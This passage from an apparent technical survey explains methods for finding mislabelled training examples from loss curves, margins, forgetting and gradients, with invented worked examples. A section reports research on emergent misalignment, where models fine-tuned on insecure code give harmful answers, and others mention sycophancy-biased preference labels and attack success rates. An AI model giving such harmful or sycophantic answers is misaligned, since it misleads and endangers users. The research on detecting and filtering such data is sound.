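| Mislabelled | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

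The rare example and the mislabelled example have the same confidence and nearly the same variability. The visible difference is that the mislabelled row dips after the first epoch, when similar examples with correct labels pull the model away from the wrong label, but averaging hides this dip.

### Counting forgetting events

An older statistic counts how often the model forgets an example it had already learned. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) defined a forgetting event as a training step after which the network misclassifies an example that it classified correctly before the step. Checking every example after every step would take far too much computation, so they checked an example only when it came up in a training batch and compared the result with that of the previous check. This requires one stored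 bit and one counter per example and gives a lower bound on the true count.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the examples were "unforgettable" in all five training runs: the network learned them and never misclassified them afterward. On the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, the share was 31.3%. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the most forgotten examples were ones with changed labels, and no example with a changed label was unforgettable. The network forgot the same images much less often when they had their original labels.

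Counting forgetting events did poorly at detecting wrong labels in a later test. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) ranked examples by their number of forgetting events in datasets where 10% of the labels were wrong. The AUC was 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. An AUC below 0.5 means the mislabelled examples typically had *fewer* forgetting events than the correctly labelled ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network often learns a wrong label so late that little time remains to forget it. The invented table contains such a case, where the mislabelled example has no forgetting events and the disputed one has three.

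The two results are compatible because Toneva and colleagues described the extreme end of the ranking, while an AUC measures all of it. They also ranked examples that the network never learned as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. That rule catches wrong labels that the network hasn't learned by the end of a short run, but it does little when training continues until the network has fitted nearly everything, as it did in the later study.

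### Margins and planted errors

A probability of 0.001 and one of 0.00001 contribute almost equally to an average, although the second reflects a much firmer rejection of the label. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, therefore worked with the scores that the network computes before the softmax. The margin in epoch t is the score of the given label minus the highest score of any other label:

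Mₜ(x, y) = zₜ,ᵧ(x) − max over k ≠ y of zₜ,ₖ(x).

The area under the margin, or AUM, is the average of the margin Mₜ over the epochs. Computing it requires logging two scores per example per epoch. The margin is negative whenever the model scores another answer above the label, and it becomes strongly negative when gradients from similar examples keep pushing the model away from the label, as described in the previous section.

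With two classes the margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), so we can calculate the AUMs of the invented examples from the table. They are 3.67 for the easy example, 0.24 for the hard one, 0 for the disputed one, −0.43 for the mislabelled one and −0.47 for the rare one. The rare example looks slightly more suspicious than the mislabelled one because its AUM is lower, even though its label is correct.

A ranking also needs a cutoff, and zero is a poor choice. With 40% of the labels wrong, most CIFAR-10 examples with a negative AUM were mislabelled, but on CIFAR-100 up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples had a negative AUM too. Pleiss and colleagues find the cutoff by planting errors of their own:

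1. Out of N training examples in c classes, pick N/(c + 1) at random and assign them to a new class that does not exist. For 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,100 images.
2. Train until the first scheduled reduction of the learning rate, before the network has memorised the difficult labels, and record the AUM of every example.
3. Take the 99th percentile of the planted examples' AUMs. Flag every other example at or below that value.
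4. Repeat with a different planted set, to check the examples that served as plants the first time.

The fictitious class guarantees that every planted label is wrong, whereas a random existing class might happen to correct a label that was already wrong. The two shortened runs together take about as much compute as one normal training run.

The percentile controls how many errors the method misses. If real errors behave like the planted ones, about 99% of them fall below the cutoff. But the percentile does not limit how many correct labels also fall below the cutoff, which matters most when there are few errors.

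With many random errors, precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that the method flags) were both consistently at least 90%. The weakest results came from CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet with few errors. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, training without the flagged examples reduced test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. A network trained on only the correctly labelled examples reached 9.7%.

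On the unmodified CIFAR-100, the method removed 13% of the training set and lowered the test error by 1.2 percentage points. These results do not show how many of the removed images were mislabelled, because Pleiss and colleagues set out to remove highly ambiguous images as well.

### A detector trained on whole trajectories

All of these statistics discard most of the curve. In *Learning from Training Dynamics*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to learn which features of the curve identify wrong labels. They corrupted some of the CIFAR-100 labels, trained an image classifier on them, and saved the probability it assigned to each given label at each epoch. They then trained an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, to predict from each curve whether the label had been corrupted.

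The detector worked on other datasets without retraining. On a set of 100,000 clothing photographs with many naturally occurring label errors, a classifier trained on all of them reached 64.2% accuracy. Removing the examples that AUM flagged raised this to 66.5%, and removing those that the LSTM flagged raised it to 68.2%. Cleaning with AUM worked better when Jia and colleagues corrupted 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, giving 31.7% accuracy compared with 30.1% for the LSTM.

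They also estimated which epochs mattered for three mislabelled images that the detector had caught. The first half of training mattered more, which supports Pleiss and colleagues' decision to stop early. The later paper *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (2024) also adds deliberately corrupted labels, but puts them in the dataset under inspection and then clusters the trajectories.

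A learned detector can exploit details such as the early dip in the invented table, but it depends on the label errors in its training data resembling real ones. Jia and colleagues made some of their label errors more realistic by confusing only related classes, such as two from the same group of animals, and the LSTM still outperformed AUM on them.

### Correct labels that are slow to learn

Labels that a model learns slowly can still be correct, and in a carefully checked dataset they usually are. Wenderoth fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the medical exam questions, reviewed the 100 hardest-to-learn examples by hand, and found no wrong labels. The questions came from official exams, so they probably contained few errors. The model also knew very little medicine. Its accuracy rose to 87.7% on the training questions but never exceeded about 36% on other questions, which had four options each.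 It was memorising answers it couldn't work out, so it learned slowly because it lacked knowledge rather than because the labels conflicted with what it believed.

*Dataset Cartography* contains indirect evidence on the same point. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that a model trained on only the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for one trained on a random third. That would be very surprising if much of the hard third were mislabeled. Toneva and colleagues likewise found that the most often forgotten images in the original CIFAR-10 tended to be unusual or visually confusing, such as a truck against a brown background.

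Maini and colleagues created each kind of difficulty separately. For *complex* examples, they mixed handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and corrupted 10% of the labels in each. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as the mislabelled examples. For *rare* examples, they grouped CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes, each with five subgroups ranging from 500 images down to 32. Learning time closely followed subgroup size, with smaller subgroups taking longer even though their labels were correct.

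Confusing these cases can considerably reduce accuracy. When Maini and colleagues removed the examples that the network had learned last, test accuracy fell further than when they removed examples at random. The slow examples included rare ones that the network needed.

### Second-split forgetting

A wrong label and a rare example differ in what happens when the model trains on new data. New examples will contradict the wrong label, but they will mostly be irrelevant to the rare one. Maini and colleagues turned this into a test:

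1. Split the data at random into halves A and B.
2. Train on A until the network classifies all of it correctly.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone. After every epoch, check its answers on A.
4. For each example in A, record the first epoch after which the network never again gives the label. This is its second-split forgetting time, and a short time is suspicious.

A developer has to record whether the model gets each example right at each epoch of the second stage. Checking the labels in B requires swapping the halves and repeating the process.

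In the mixed dataset, forgetting time separated mislabelled examples from complex ones with correct labels, and it had little relation to the size of a subgroup. Maini and colleagues proved a version of the result for a linear classifier in which different groups of inputs have orthogonal centres. The examples in B that share a group with a mislabelled example soon push its prediction towards the correct class. No examples in B share a group with a rare example, so nothing pushes its prediction consistently in either direction, and the classifier forgets it much later. If training on B continues forever, the classifier forgets both, so only the time of forgetting distinguishes them.

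They also compared several statistics on images with 10% of the labels wrong. The entries are AUCs for finding the wrong labels.

| Statistic | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch from which the answer stays correct | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of epochs with a correct answer | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Cumulative confidence | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
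| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

In the paper's results, second-split forgetting is not better than the alternatives on every dataset, although the paper says it is. Cumulative confidence, which ranks examples as the cartography average does, is slightly better on CIFAR-10, and the share of correct epochs is better on CIFAR-100. The combined ranking is the best of the six on all three datasets. The most literal measure of learning speed, in the first row, is among the weakest, probably because it depends on a single epoch. It was also less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.52 between runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.81 for second-split forgetting.

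The method also found errors in text. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on half of a set of film-review sentences and then on the other half. They list ten sentences that the model had forgotten by the third epoch of the second stage, and all ten have wrong labels. One of them, "Lacks depth", is labeled positive.

Second-split forgetting can flag a correct label if the model has learned a shortcut. In a set of horses and aeroplanes, the earliest-forgotten images included aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The network had apparently learned to classify images by background, so these correctly labelled images contradicted its rule. The method is also sensitive to the learning rate in the second stage. At a very low rate, a large network can learn B without forgetting anything from A, and at a very high rate it may forget everything.

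The method also depends on the second half contradicting the wrong labels in the first, which it won't do if the supervisor made the same mistake in both. Maini and colleagues did not construct disputed examples, and the method gives no clear prediction for them, since similar examples in the second half may support either answer.

### Uncertainty with a sign

A more recent statistic is meant to separate hard examples from mislabelled ones within a single training run. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when the model is certain and largest when it gives every answer the same probability. On medical images, entropy fell steadily for most correct labels and stayed high for wrong ones. But it also stayed high for some hard examples with correct labels, and their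 curves looked almost the same as those for wrong labels.

Agreement with the label separated the two better. For a hard example, the model's preferred answer usually came to match the label as training went on. For a mislabelled one, it mostly kept disagreeing. So Li and colleagues give the entropy a plus sign in epochs when the model's top answer matches the given label and a minus sign when it doesn't, and add up the results:

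SEI(x, y) = Σₜ sₜ · (−Σₖ pₜ,ₖ ln pₜ,ₖ), with sₜ = +1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

SEI stands for signed entropy integral, and a low value suggests that an example's label may be wrong. To compute it, a developer needs the probability of every answer at each epoch, or at least the entropy of those probabilities and the top answer. The cutoff again comes from examples planted in a fictitious class, this time from their average SEI.

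For the invented trajectories, the easy example scores 0.96, the disputed one 0, the hard one −0.24, and the rare and mislabelled ones both −0.99. The score separates the hard example from the mislabelled one, as intended. It can't distinguish the rare example from the mislabelled one, because their trajectories spend equally long on the wrong side of one half.

The formula can also make a false label look less suspect than a correct one when the model holds firm beliefs. Suppose the probability of a false label stays at 0.02 for all six epochs. The model contradicts the label throughout, but it is so certain that the entropy is only 0.098 per epoch, and the SEI is −0.59. The rare example with the correct label, at −0.99, would look more suspect. AUM instead puts the firmly contradicted label far below everything else, at −3.89. Signed entropy therefore suits models that remain somewhat unsure,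 which may rule out a pretrained model that is certain about Canberra.

Despite this weakness, the method beat ten others in tests by Li and colleagues, who corrupted labels in three medical image collections. In one condition, they favoured the classes that a reference classifier tended to confuse. On skin lesions with 10% of the labels corrupted in this way, signed entropy had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 47.8%, compared with 43.0% for AUM. With 40% corrupted, the scores were 75.0% and 64.5%.

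Some of signed entropy's lead comes from the choice of model. The main results use CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text. With an ordinary image network instead, signed entropy scored 65.1% on the skin lesions at 30% corruption, slightly below AUM's 66.0% in the main comparison. AUM is still hard to beat by a wide margin six years after its publication.

Li and colleagues also compared the methods on errors that were not artificially introduced, using chest X-rays with labels extracted from radiology reports. They took the majority vote of five radiologists as the truth. Signed entropy found the labels that disagreed with this vote with an F1 of 83.6%, and AUM with 80.3%. They excluded scans with missing or uncertain labels, and say that ambiguous annotations and disagreement between annotators are outside the scope of the method.

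### Disputed examples

Disagreement between annotators slows learning by itself. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, used about 3,100 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The annotators judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The entropy of their 100 answers measures how disputed a pair is and can be calculated before any training.

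Steele fine-tuned six language models on these pairs mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones, with the majority answer as the label, and recorded the loss at 39 checkpoints over five epochs. The area under the loss curve is the average:

AULC = (1/39) Σₜ ℓ(t).

In all 25 combinations of model, dataset and training method, more disputed pairs tended to have higher values, meaning the model learned them more slowly. The rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.43, and 21 of them remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation, so most of the differences in learning speed have other causes.

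The area under the loss curve ranks examples almost exactly as the cartography average does, with a correlation stronger than −0.99, because both average the same probability, one with a logarithm and one without. Both measures should therefore fail in the same way to separate disputed examples from mislabelled ones.

Most of the runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. The correction is built from two thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. Under LoRA, the loss on disputed pairs rose during training. For RoBERTa at rank 4, it rose by 0.17 between the first and last checkpoints, while the loss on pairs that people agreed about fell by 0.59. With full fine-tuning, the loss fell by 0.75 on disputed pairs and by 1.05 on agreed pairs.

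The hundred-example model predicts that the loss on a wrong label will rise early in training. The loss also rises this way on examples where people disagree about the answer and the label is the most popular one. These labels aren't wrong in the ordinary sense. The rise doesn't depend on training toward a single answer, because the loss still rose by 0.18 when Steele trained RoBERTa on the full distribution of 100 answers.

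Steele attributes the rise to the low rank leaving the model too little room to fit both groups. Rank 16 gives the model more room than rank 4, yet the rise was larger at rank 16 in eight of nine comparisons, so this explanation fits the results poorly. A simpler possibility is that the models trained with LoRA had learned less by the end of their runs. The LoRA runs used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, and RoBERTa's accuracy on new pairs was 54% to 60% at rank 4, compared with 67% to 69% with full fine-tuning. If that is the reason, the loss on disputed pairs might start falling later in training. Longer runs or higher learning rates could show whether it does.

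Steele also replaced 30% and then 60% of the labels on undisputed pairs with random ones. The average area under the pairs' loss curves rose only slightly, from 0.719 to 0.726 at 30% and 0.728 at 60%. This may not count against finding wrong labels by their loss, because the paper defines the loss with respect to the majority answer. If that definition also applies here, the experiment measured how much the random labels disturbed learning of the right answers, not how slowly the model learned the random labels themselves.

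The loss curve alone can't distinguish disputed examples from mislabelled ones, but information from outside the training run can help. If several more people label an example that the model learns slowly and they disagree with each other, the example is disputed. If they agree on a different answer, the given label was probably wrong.

### From encoders to generative models

In *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models*, Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues (2025) argue that methods for detecting wrong labels in encoder models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, do not transfer to generative models, such as GPT-2, because a generative model's confidence is unreliable. Encoder models read the whole input and, with a small added layer, choose among a fixed set of classes, while generative models write their answer one token at a time. Their method, TDRanker,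 ranks examples by correctness, a statistic from *Dataset Cartography*, instead of confidence. Correctness is the share of epochs in which the model's answer matches the given label.

They corrupted 5% or 10% of the labels in three datasets, trained GPT-2 and BERT for 20 epochs, and checked the lowest-ranked 10% of the examples. The table gives the percentage of those examples whose labels needed correcting.

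| Dataset (labels corrupted) | Model | Random choice | Mean confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (10%) | GPT-2 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 34 |
| QNLI (10%) | BERT | 15 | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| MELD (10%) | GPT-2 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 42 |
| MELD (10%) | BERT | 16 | 20 | 16 | 48 |
| OpenBookQA (5%) | GPT-2 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenBookQA (5%) | BERT | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

In the first row, mean confidence finds fewer errors on GPT-2 than random choice does. But it also does no better than random choice on BERT in two of the three datasets, even though it was supposed to work on models like BERT, so the difference between encoders and generative models cannot be the whole explanation. Random choice ranges from 8% to 16% where 10% of the labels were corrupted, so small differences in the table mean little.

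The definition of confidence is a more likely cause. Swayamdipta and colleagues average the probability of the *given label*, whereas Hanafi and colleagues use the model's confidence in the answer it *generated*. When the model firmly contradicts a wrong label, the first score is close to zero and the second is close to one, so ranking by the second would make these wrong labels look safe. Correctness avoids this problem because it compares the model's answer with the given label. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that a detector has to use the given label, but not whether the original confidence statistic works on GPT-2.

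Steele's results give some reason to think it might. Two of the six models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, were generative models, and the link between disagreement and the loss on the given label was stronger for them than for the encoders at the same LoRA rank. However, Steele had fitted them with a classification layer, so they chose among three classes instead of writing answers.

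TDRanker also found bad inputs. In one set of real questions to a chatbot, Hanafi and colleagues found problems in 52 of the 100 lowest-ranked examples and in only one of the 100 highest-ranked. In 20 examples from this set, the label was fine and the only problem was in the question's text, often its grammar. In another task, GPT-2 had to rewrite questions. This task had no fixed answer, so a larger language model judged whether each rewrite matched the annotator's. The ranking was much less informative there. In one of the two datasets, serious errors in the original questions were only five percentage points more common at the bottom of the ranking than at the top.

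All the models in this study were small. Hanafi and colleagues ranked examples with BERT, GPT-2 and a model with 256 million parameters, and they caution that the results may not hold for larger language models. Their main runs also lasted 20 epochs, whereas developers often fine-tune large models for only one or two. After a single epoch, the confidence average is just one probability, the correctness score is either zero or one, and forgetting events can't be counted in the usual way because that requires seeing each example more than once.

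## Comparing the gradients of individual examples

Comparing gradients takes only one saved copy of the model (a checkpoint), so it works even after a single epoch. It also shows which other examples a label conflicts with, which a loss curve does not. A high loss on the label "Sydney" shows only that the model gives that label a low probability. By the first-order rule, a training step on one example raises the loss on another when the inner product of their gradients is negative. A developer can therefore list the training examples whose loss a suspicious label would raise. If these are other phrasings of the question about Australia, all labelled "Canberra", the suspicious label is worth rechecking.

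Researchers compare an example's gradient with the average gradient of its batch, with the gradients of a few trusted examples, or with itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and three training examples have the gradients

A = (3, 1), B = (2, 2), C = (−4, 2).

Examples A and B have correct labels, and C has a wrong one. The inner products of their gradients are A·B = 8, A·C = −10 and B·C = −4, so a small gradient descent step on C raises the loss on both A and B. The table gives the inner product of each example's gradient with four different gradients.

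| Example | Batch average | Average of the other two | Trusted example (1, 1) | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.67 | −1 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 2 | −7 | −2 | 20 |

C's gradient has a positive dot product with the batch average, even though it opposes the gradients of both A and B, because the average includes C's own gradient. C's product with itself adds 20 to the sum, while its products with A and B subtract a total of 14. A step on this batch therefore lowers the loss on C, but by less than it lowers the loss on A or B, although C has the longest gradient. Leaving C's own gradient out of the average makes the product negative, which shows the conflict.

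Now suppose further training shrinks the gradients of A and B to a fifth of their length and leaves C's unchanged. The batch average becomes (−1, 0.87). Its product with C is 5.73, and its products with A and B are slightly negative. The wrong label now dominates the step, and the losses on the correct labels rise. A low product with the batch average therefore suggests a wrong label only early in training.

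### Alignment with the batch average

For a batch of b examples, the alignment of example i is

aᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ · ḡ, with ḡ = (1/b) Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ.

Liu, Lin and Jaggi divided this by the length of ḡ to measure how much each example contributes to a step. To measure agreement regardless of gradient length, they used the cosine, which is the inner product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. In their network for handwritten digits, the average cosine between the gradients of correctly labelled images was much higher than between those of randomly labelled ones.

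They also trained a network on only the difficult images in CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on the easy images improved substantially. Training on the easy images barely helped with the difficult ones. This suggests that a hard example with a correct label still moves the parameters in a direction that helps other examples, which one wouldn't expect of a wrong label with the same loss.

Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, measured alignment for labels that an image does *not* have as well as for the one it does. For each image x and each class c, they computed the gradient that x would produce if its label were c, and took the inner product with the actual batch gradient:

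A_c = average of ∇ℓ(c, x) · ḡ over images and batches.

The larger A_c is, the faster the probability of class c rises. Pan and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 in which crowd workers had mislabelled about 40% of the images. Early in training, A_c was highest for the true class, even on mislabelled images. Later, A_c for the given label overtook A_c for the true class, much as C came to dominate the batch in the worked example.

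In practice nobody knows the true class, and computing a gradient for every possible label is expensive. Pan and colleagues therefore turned the finding into a test that needs only probabilities. After each epoch t they record the gap between the given label and every other class,

d_c(t) = p_given(t) − p_c(t),

and apply the Mann–Kendall test, which counts how often later values in a series exceed earlier ones. If every gap shows a significant upward trend, they accept the label, however high its loss.

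This test can separate two of the invented trajectories from the previous section that averaging could not. The probability of the rare example's correct label rises at every epoch, which gives a test statistic of 2.63. This is above 2.33, the threshold for the 1% significance level that Pan and colleagues use. The probability of the mislabelled example's label dips first, so the example scores 1.72 and fails. But if that probability kept rising for two more epochs, the example would pass too. The easy example narrowly fails, at 2.21, because its label's probability levels off near 1. To avoid losing such examples, Pan and colleagues also accept any label that an existing method, such as a loss threshold, accepts.

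Adding the trend test helped most when the errors were systematic. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels swapped for a related class, it raised the test accuracy of a network trained on data cleaned with AUM from 61.3% to 63.8%. With 20% of labels replaced at random, accuracy stayed at about 72.5%. The method assumes that images of a given class carry their true label more often than any other label. The CIFAR networks also had no beliefs from pretraining.

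### Alignment with a trusted set

If most labels in a batch share an error, the batch average contains the error too. A developer can instead compare each example with m examples that somebody has checked:

sᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ · (1/m) Σᵥ ∇ℓᵥ.

A negative value means that a step on example i raises the loss on the trusted examples. Influence functions refine this by estimating what would happen if the developer gave example i slightly more weight and retrained the model to convergence:

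Iᵢ = −∇L_trusted · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how gradients change as the parameters move. The minus sign reverses the scale, so a positive influence now means harm to the trusted examples. The Hessian has one row for each model parameter, so researchers have to approximate its inverse for a language model.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this method to find biased labels in preference data. Annotators produce this data by choosing the better of two responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new responses. Annotators may favour a response because it is long or flatters the user. To imitate this, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a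 second experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour more sycophantic ones.

They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and computed each label's influence on a trusted set. For length, this set held 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was concise, and for sycophancy, it held 171 in which the better response was objective. Influence found the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Other scores, including the model's confidence in the given label, reached about 0.6. The trusted set therefore added information beyond the model's confidence, but the experiment did not test loss trajectories.

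The method also found errors that nobody had planted. In the original dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels it flagged as most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. They judged 38 of the flagged labels correct and called the remaining 15 ties.

In a simulation, Min and colleagues used the influence of individual labels to correct a labeller's general strategy. A simulated non-expert labelled 8,218 comparisons, giving the wrong weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers used each label's influence on 432 expert-labelled comparisons to separate helpful labels from harmful ones, then adjusted the weights with a simple classifier based on the difference between the two groups. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%. The simulation assumed that both labellers would score each quality identically, which real labellers may not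 do.

A trusted set of 50 comparisons was enough to detect the biases. It is easier to trust somebody on 50 comparisons than on 15,000, but the developer still has to decide whom to trust. The method has no independent standard of bias, so if the trusted set favours concise answers, it will flag labels that favour long ones, including some that are right. In the worked example, if a supervisor supplied a trusted gradient of (−1, −1), the method would flag A and B but not C. The trusted examples also have to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took them from a different preference dataset, the AUC was only 0.62.

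Trusted examples may also be useless if the model has already learned them, because their gradients are then close to zero and point in mostly random directions. This may explain a negative result that Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *C-Score*. They trained image classifiers on 40 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, which the network labelled itself. The cosine between the two groups' last-layer gradients stayed within about 0.002 of zero, even when half of the unlabelled images came from another dataset and accuracy fell from 71% to 63%. These figures are averages over the last ten of 200 epochs, when the network had probably already fitted its 40 labelled images. Keeping the trusted examples out of training prevents the model from fitting them in this way.

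### Self-influence

Garima and colleagues call their method TracIn. It estimates the influence of example i on example j by adding up the first-order effects at several checkpoints:

TracIn(i, j) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓᵢ(θₖ) · ∇ℓⱼ(θₖ),

where θₖ are the parameters at checkpoint k and ηₖ is the step size. If i and j are the same example, the result is its self-influence,

Σₖ ηₖ ‖∇ℓᵢ(θₖ)‖².

An example with a wrong label tends to have a large gradient for much of training. With a step size of 0.1 and the two checkpoints from the worked example, the self-influence is 1.04 for A, 0.83 for B and 4 for C.

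To test this, Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10. Each new label was the wrong class that an earlier model had scored highest, so the errors were plausible. They trained a network on the altered data and ranked the images by self-influence. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, so at least 40% of the labels in it were wrong. Two older methods, one of them based on influence functions, found less than half of the errors in the top fifth of their rankings. Self-influence revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks at a later one. Garima and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

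*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends self-influence for choosing which labels to recheck, on the grounds that it has a firmer theoretical basis than the size of the loss. For TracIn's version, at least, the difference is smaller than this suggests. Self-influence compares an example with no other example. In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient is the outer product of p − y (prediction minus label) and the layer's input h, so its squared length is

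‖p − y‖² ‖h‖².

The first factor depends only on the model's probabilities. It is 1.94 for the label "Sydney" when the model puts 98% on Canberra and 1% on Sydney, and 0.98 for any label when the model spreads its probability evenly over fifty towns. Because the factor is only about twice as large for a contradicted label as for an unknown one, the two are hard to tell apart by self-influence, as they are by the loss curve.

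### Reducing the cost

Ordinary training computes one combined gradient per batch, so getting gradients for individual examples takes extra computation, and saving them takes a lot of storage. In Min and colleagues' experiments on preference data, one gradient had 42 million entries and took up 160 megabytes, even though they trained only a small LoRA correction. Storing 100,000 such gradients would take 16 terabytes.

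Random projection reduces the number of entries in each gradient while roughly preserving the gradients' inner products. The developer multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix G, which has d rows and one column per parameter. If the entries of G are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, then (Gu) · (Gv) equals u · v on average, and a larger d makes the estimate less noisy. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes with a related method. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours, but computing the influence scores afterwards took 92 seconds.

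Another way to reduce computation is to use the gradients of only a few layers, often just the last one. Garima and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, but it may not be the best choice for language models. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added wrong labels to text datasets and fine-tuned four language models on them. Scores from the middle attention layers identified harmful examples better than scores from the first or last layers. Averaging over layers can make opposite scores cancel out, and ranking the examples within each layer before combining the results often worked better than averaging.

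### Tracing harmful answers back to insecure code

Fine-tuning a language model on code with security flaws can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested whether gradients could connect the answers to the code. They used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, one from the Qwen family and one from the Mistral family. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and kept the answers that another AI model judged clearly misaligned. They then scored each of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar its gradient was, on average, to the gradients of those answers.

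The insecure examples tended to score higher, with an AUC of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. The same method and code produced a useful ranking for Mistral but a poor one for Qwen. A developer who doesn't already know which examples are bad can't compute the AUC, so they have no easy way to tell how far to trust the ranking.

The result also depended on whether the model had already been trained on insecure code and on which harmful answers were used. Before that training, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so the clear signal in Mistral appeared only afterward. The fine-tuned Mistral still gave an AUC of 0.832 with Qwen's harmful answers. The fine-tuned Qwen gave 0.247 with Mistral's harmful answers, which means the secure code usually scored higher than the insecure code.

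Familiarity could also explain part of the separation, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on their secure counterparts. Testing the models on unseen insecure code would help settle this. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about labels that contradict a belief, because the insecure code is a bad demonstration rather than a false answer to a question.

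A weak signal for individual examples may still be good enough for filtering a large dataset. Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples by their similarity to known unsafe responses and removed the top 20%. They used a small model and the gradients of only its last four blocks of layers, so computing all the gradients took about an hour on eight H100 processors. A Qwen model trained on the remaining examples gave in to 37% of one kind of automated attack, compared with 47.7% without filtering and 47.3% when the 20% removed were those a language model judged least safe. For a Llama model, removing 20% lowered the attack success rate from 38% to 30%, but removing 40% brought it back up to 39%.

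### Format, length and topic

Gradients can differ for reasons unrelated to whether a label is true. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks so that the answers took seven forms, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured text. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same form of answer had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same questions with different forms of answer had a cosine similarity of about zero. This held for models from four families.

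A cosine of zero doesn't mean that two gradients oppose each other, so a difference in format mostly removes evidence of agreement rather than creating evidence of conflict. But if a developer ranks examples by how closely their gradients align with those of a trusted set of multiple-choice answers, a correct label in another format will end up near the bottom.

The gradients of two correct labels can conflict. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on two questions. Training it to answer "yes" to one gives p − y = (−0.5, 0.5), and training it to answer "no" to the other gives (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of these vectors is −0.5, so the gradients conflict if the model represents the two questions at all similarly. A trusted set of mostly "yes" answers would therefore count against correct "no" answers.

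An unusually long gradient inflates every inner product computed with it, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that this exaggerates the influence of outliers. Using the cosine instead corrects for this, but it also removes information about how strongly the model disagrees with a label. The length of the answer can also affect the score. In six of eleven large subsets of the fine-tuning data, the examples that Reddy and colleagues removed were at least 20% shorter than those they kept. They point out that the other subsets showed little difference or the opposite pattern, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

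Topic has a similar effect, since an example can affect a prediction without containing the same claim or error. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked influence scores by retraining small language models on controlled datasets. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. Somebody therefore has to read the examples that oppose a suspicious label before treating them as evidence against it.

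Pan and colleagues' measure A_c avoids some of these problems because it compares different labels for the same input. The gradients for "Sydney" and "Canberra" come from the same question, in the same format and at nearly the same length. If one aligns better with the batch than the other, the difference is therefore more likely to reflect what the other examples imply about the answer.

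## How language models learn known, unknown and contradicted facts

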